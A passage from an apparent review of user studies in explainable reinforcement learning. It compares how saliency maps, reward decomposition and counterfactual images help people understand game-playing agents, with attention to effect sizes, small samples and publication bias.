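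People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). No group's predictions improved over the session.

Counterfactual images also had an early success in the Space Invaders study by Olson and colleagues (2021), where non-experts got much better at spotting a flawed agent. The table lists these studies alongside others that tested similar explanations.

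| Explanation | Study | Participants | Environment and task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | 31 students | Breakout: pick the more robust agent | Same videos without maps | 58% right, after many switched |
| Saliency maps | Puri and colleagues | 40 strong amateurs | Chess: solve puzzles | No map | 72% solved, against 57% |
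| Saliency maps | Anderson and colleagues | 124 students | Strategy game: describe the agent | Groups without maps | Slightly better (p = 0.086) |
| Saliency maps | Huber, Weitz and colleagues | End users | Pac-Man: understand strategies | Summaries without maps | No better |
| Saliency maps | Towers and colleagues | 100 online workers | Ms. Pac-Man: pick the agent's goal | Chance (25%) | 23% right |
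| Reward decomposition | Anderson and colleagues | 124 students | Strategy game: describe the agent | Groups without bars | Better (p = 0.012) |
| Reward decomposition | Septon and colleagues | 127 online workers | Motorway: identify priorities | Videos alone | Better (p = 0.014 to 0.018) |
| Reward decomposition | Septon and colleagues | 159 online workers | Pac-Man: identify priorities | Videos alone | Better (p < 0.001) |
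| Counterfactual images | Olson and colleagues | Non-experts | Space Invaders: spot the flawed agent | No such images | 90% right, against 57% |
| Counterfactual images | *GANterfactual-RL* | 53 online workers | Pac-Man: understand strategies | Original states only | 1.65 out of 3, against 0.8 |
| Counterfactual images | *GANterfactual-RL* | The same 53 people | Pac-Man: choose the right agent | Original states only | No better |
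| Counterfactual images | Singh and colleagues | 70 online workers | Grid kitchen: find the cause of a failure | Videos and snapshots only | 65% right, against 27% |
| Alternative actions | ACTER | Non-experts | Motorway: diagnose a crash | Explanations without alternatives | No better |
| Team summaries and answers | Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 people from university mailing lists | Search and rescue: answer questions about the team | Adapted older methods | More right answers |
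| Live messages | Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 people | Overcooked: cook with the agent | No messages | No significant difference |

Reward decomposition helped in all three comparisons. Saliency maps had mixed results. In a single study, counterfactual images helped with one task but not another.

### How much small samples explain

Small samples must explain some of the conflicting results, since two identical studies with 50% power disagree half the time about whether an effect is significant. If small samples were the main cause, the studies would all be measuring roughly the same benefit, and the null results would be concentrated among the smallest studies. But the studies by Boggess and colleagues found the largest gains with the fewest participants.

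Comparing the estimates themselves is a better check. The next table gives approximate values of Cohen's d, calculated from the reported percentages and test statistics. Where participants answered several questions of the same kind, the intervals assume a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers.

| Explanation and task | Study | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, picking a goal (against chance) | Towers and colleagues | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
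| Saliency maps, describing the agent | Anderson and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Saliency maps, solving chess puzzles | Puri and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Reward bars, describing the agent | Anderson and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Counterfactual images, understanding strategies | *GANterfactual-RL* | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Counterfactual images, choosing an agent | *GANterfactual-RL* | −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.3 |
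| Counterfactual images, diagnosing failures | Singh and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The seven estimates differ too much for their average to describe any of the tasks well. The interval for picking a goal from saliency maps ends at 0.1, while the intervals for understanding strategies and diagnosing failures with counterfactual images start at 0.3 and 0.6.

Sample size does explain some individual nulls. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group. But each group had only about 31 people, enough to reliably detect a d of about 0.7, so a smaller gain from one explanation alone could easily have missed significance. To show that the explanations work only in combination, they would have to test whether the gain from both exceeds the sum of the separate gains. With groups this size, that test would reliably detect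 only an extra gain of about one standard deviation. The maps alone may have helped moderately or not at all.

The evidence for the reward bars is also a little weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned sessions rather than individual students to conditions, but their analysis treats the students as independent. Students who attended the same session may have had similar timetables or friends in common. If sessions had ten people each and scores within a session correlated at 0.05, the p-value for the bars would rise from 0.012 to about 0.04.

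The study in *GANterfactual-RL* was small too. It was planned to detect an effect of 0.7, which the paper calls medium but is close to the usual figure for a large effect, and exclusions cut the group that saw the new images from 30 people to 23. Even so, the null result for choosing an agent is informative. People who saw the images did slightly worse than the control group, and the interval for the effect has an upper end of about 0.3, so the images very probably helped much less with this task than with understanding strategies.

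### A null result that more people would not change

In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, 91 of the 400 answers given with saliency maps (22.75%) were correct. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 27%, which would include the 25% expected from guessing.

Each of the 100 participants gave four answers, so the answers may not be independent. But the number of people with several right answers was almost exactly what guessing would produce, which suggests that each person's answers were only weakly related. Even if each person's four answers counted as one, the interval would run from about 15% to 31%.

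These limits allow only a small benefit. If some people learned the goal from the map and everyone else guessed evenly, a score of 27% would mean about 3% of answers came from knowing the goal, and a score of 31% would mean about 8%. A map that revealed the goal to one person in five would have produced a score of 40%.

The study had no group without explanations, but its design makes 25% a fair substitute for that group's score. The team paired each of 20 moments from the game with all four goals, so the picture of the game gave no clue to the goal. Anyone who answered from the picture alone would be right a quarter of the time on average, whatever their habits. People could score above or below 25% only through luck or because of the explanation.

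The result covers 20 moments in one game, one way of drawing the maps, and members of the public. It does not show that saliency maps are useless in other tasks, only that recruiting more people of the same kind would not make these maps useful for finding an agent's goal. If anything, people did slightly worse with the maps than when they simply read the agent's next action, which gave 115 right answers out of 400. That difference could be chance, since a simple test that treats all the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05.

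### The task and the explanation have to match

If results differ because tasks differ, the same explanation should help with one task and fail with another even when the people, agent and game stay the same. Two studies in the table show this. In one, *GANterfactual-RL*, counterfactual images helped people work out what mattered to each agent but not which agent would score more or live longer. The paper suggests that the second task requires knowledge of the game as well as the agents. For example, an aggressive Pac-Man agent can outscore one that survives longer because blue ghosts are worth so many points, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

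In the strategy game built by Anderson and colleagues, explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent, but their effect on people's predictions varied with the situation.

- **Easy choices.** At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little to add.
- **Choices with a simple answer.** At three others, people who saw both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one case, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people who had seen both explanations tried to take everything into account.
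- **Counter-intuitive choices.** At two points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The researchers think they needed the saliency maps to see how closely the agent watched its own health.

People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. The researchers conclude that averaging over the situations cancels out the effects. A team that chose mostly easy situations, or mostly ones with a simple answer, would have reached a different conclusion about the same explanations.

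Effects can cancel out in a similar way with image classifiers. In an experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), saliency maps made people's predictions of an AI's answers more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. The researchers argue that the maps make people consider that the AI might be mistaken.

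A test's result then depends on how often the AI is wrong in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that maps raise accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 when the AI is right. Accuracy would rise by 10 points in a test where the AI is always wrong, fall by 3.5 points where it is wrong on one question in ten, and stay the same where it is wrong on one in three. Three careful teams could therefore report a benefit, a harm and a null result for the same maps.

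The two explanations in the strategy game also taught people different things. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting its own side, although in practice it seemed to attack its own units only when it had no other choice. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed these exaggerated predictions, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, all eight would have seen them about one time in 256. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers picked out this point from 18 kinds of statement they had coded. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps, which could easily be chance.

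Reward decomposition probably succeeds so often because researchers usually ask about what it shows. Septon and colleagues asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritised, and the bars displayed exactly that. They say that reward decomposition may have suited the task so well that the choice of clips could add little. The bars helped less when an agent's priorities were close together. One motorway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the bars judged its priorities correctly 44% of the time if the bars appeared beside ordinary moments of its driving, and 55% if they appeared beside important moments. Without bars, the figures were 18% and 26%. The intervals for the two groups with bars overlap, so the gain from choosing important moments is uncertain.

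In most of the studies in the table, too, an explanation helped if it showed what participants were asked about and failed if it did not. Saliency maps that pointed to the green dots revealed which Breakout agent depended on them. Singh and colleagues' images showed the object that the agent expected to find, and participants had to say which object had changed. A map of influential pixels does not show a long-term goal, and an agent's announcement that it is fetching an onion does not make a player cook faster. Twelve of the 15 rows fit this pattern, and the saliency maps in the strategy game could count either way.

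Two rows do not fit the rule. ACTER showed people actions that would have avoided the crash, but this did not help them diagnose it. Saliency maps mark the objects that influence an agent, but did not help people understand Pac-Man agents in the 2021 study. It is also easy to make the rule fit, because nobody sorted these studies before knowing their results. The comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence that the task matters.

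Studies of live teamwork are similarly split. Fernandes and Sardinha found that their announcements had no significant effect in Overcooked, but they review work by Wang and colleagues that improved coordination in the same game with pictures of an agent's predicted next moves. They also review earlier work by Harbers and colleagues, who found that explanations improved people's experience but not their performance, and a study by Mercado and colleagues, who found that a more transparent assistant raised both trust and performance in operating unmanned vehicles. These experiments differ in too many ways for their results to confirm or contradict one another.

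Even a percentage score means different things in different tasks. *GANterfactual-RL* compares its counterfactual images with two earlier methods by the percentage of the maximum score that participants reached. It reports 37% for saliency maps, 50% for its own images and 60% for reward decomposition, but the image group's average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%.

More importantly, a guess was more likely to be right in the reward decomposition study than in the counterfactual study. Each reward decomposition question had three possible answers, so a guess was right a third of the time. In the counterfactual study, people picked one or two objects from a list of six. A random choice of one object would be right about 17% of the time, and a random pair about 7%, because only Pac-Man could accompany the right object without costing the point. After a correction for guessing, people knew the answer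 about 40% of the time with reward decomposition and about 46% to 52% with counterfactual images. The correction reverses the apparent ranking, but the agents also differed, so neither ranking means much.

### Explanations that fail, and false ones that help

Some explanations may fail because they contain little that a person can use. If so, studies should find no benefit across different tasks, even with enough answers to rule out a useful one. Saliency maps of game-playing agents come closest to this pattern. They did not beat plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's behavior in 2018, adding them to policy summaries did not help in 2021, and the goal-identification study rules out more than a tiny benefit on its task.

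Evidence that does not depend on participants supports the same conclusion. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found that their claims are often subjective and impossible to disprove. For example, someone might see a bright patch around a ghost and say that the agent is avoiding it. They proposed testing such claims by changing the game and checking whether the agent behaves as the claim implies, and tried this on Atari games with three kinds of saliency map. They conclude that the maps are better for exploring ideas about an agent than for explaining it. Lay participants are unlikely to draw more reliable conclusions from the maps than researchers who know the method.

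Septon and colleagues suggest why reward decomposition did better than saliency maps in similar tasks. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, whereas a map shows what it attends to, and the viewer must work out how that affects its decision. The agent also uses the values in the bars to choose its actions, while a map is calculated separately after training and may misrepresent the agent. They add that the 2021 study laid its maps over videos, where details are hard to make out, whereas their own study used still images. But the maps also failed in a study by Towers and colleagues that used still images, so motion can't be the whole problem.

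Saliency maps succeeded in chess and Breakout, so they can't be dismissed in general. In both, the viewer only needed to know where to look. The evidence is strongest against using the maps to teach lay people an agent's strategy.

A benefit to users does not prove that an explanation is accurate, either. *GANterfactual-RL* fed its images back to the three Pac-Man agents, which chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. For images made with Olson and colleagues' older method, the rate was 20% to 28%, not much better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five actions at random.

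People who saw the older images nevertheless scored 1.18 out of 3 on understanding strategies, compared with 0.8 in the control group. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting the inaccurate images to mislead people. Their one-sided test gave p = 0.953, so a test in the other direction would have given about 0.05. The images may have helped by drawing attention to objects that mattered, even if they showed the agent's response incorrectly. Olson and colleagues' method also seems to leave an object unchanged when the agent ignores it, which would help people find the flawed Space Invaders agent even if most of the images failed to change its action.

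### Do people really do badly and feel sure?

Towers and colleagues write that their own study, the one by Septon and colleagues, and *GANterfactual-RL* all found "poor objective performance despite high subjective confidence", and that ratings had little or no correlation with accuracy. They see this agreement as a sign of a systematic problem in XRL. The two earlier papers support only part of their claim.

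Neither study found poor performance throughout, since reward decomposition and counterfactual images both improved people's answers about the agents. Towers and colleagues also wrongly describe Septon and colleagues' participants as choosing the better of two agents. The participants said which of two rewards a given agent preferred.

The evidence on confidence is mixed. In Septon and colleagues' study, every group's ratings of confidence and satisfaction were above the middle of the scale. In the motorway game, the ratings did not differ between groups, even though people with reward bars gave better answers. In Pac-Man, ratings were between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the three groups with an explanation method and 4.93 in the baseline group. The ratings therefore overstated how well the weaker groups did and did not reflect much of the benefit of reward decomposition. *GANterfactual-RL*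 reports results for satisfaction but not for confidence. Its new images lowered satisfaction while raising scores, and some people complained about visual flaws in the images.

Both papers compare groups' average ratings and do not report whether individuals who felt more confident were right more often. Only Towers and colleagues tested this directly. In all three studies, ratings were an unreliable guide to how much an explanation helped.

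Ratings and performance can also move together. Singh and colleagues' counterfactual images improved diagnosis, raised satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004) and lowered reported mental workload (p < 0.001). Ratings and performance both improved in the second study by Boggess and colleagues, but in their first the new summaries improved answers and hardly changed ratings. They suspect that the older summaries looked familiar because they resembled flowcharts.

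### Selective publication

If researchers publish mainly their successes, new methods should do well in the papers that introduce them and worse when others test them. SARFA fits this pattern, since it helped in its inventors' chess study and failed in a later comparison. That comparison was not neutral either, because three of its four explanations, including the two most accurate, came from Towers's own earlier work. The clips may well have been the best explanation anyway, but a team knows how to present its own method well, so it would be worth having another group repeat the comparison.

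Some teams do publish results against their own interest. Iyer and colleagues reported that the maps they tested did no better than screenshots. One of the inventors of HIGHLIGHTS helped run Septon and colleagues' study, which found no significant benefit from the method in the motorway game. The *GANterfactual-RL* team preregistered its study and reported that several of its predictions had failed. The team also included a co-inventor of the older counterfactual method, which makes an unfair comparison with that method less likely.

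In most of these papers, however, the unfavourable result appears beside a favourable one. Studies that find only null results are harder to publish. Fernandes and Sardinha's Overcooked paper, for example, found no significant effect on performance and was accepted at a 2026 conference only as an extended abstract, though one case is not enough to show that the null result was the reason.

The p-values offer a rough check on whether the successes are mostly luck. If an effect is real and a study has 80% power, about three in four of its significant p-values will be below 0.01. If there is no effect and only significant results are published, one in five will be. Anderson et al., Septon et al., Singh et al., Boggess et al. and *GANterfactual-RL* all report p-values for improved performance. Most of these p-values are below 0.01, which would be unlikely if the results were only luck, though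 the five papers are a small and uneven set and many of the p-values come from the same participants. The effects may still be exaggerated, because publishing only significant results makes real effects look larger.

An XRL team can also drop an unfavourable user study and still publish the method with automatic measures alone, whereas in many fields a failed experiment leaves nothing to publish. The resulting paper will look like most others in XRL. Nobody knows how often this happens. If teams registered their studies before recruiting participants, as the *GANterfactual-RL* team did, others could count the registered studies that were never published.
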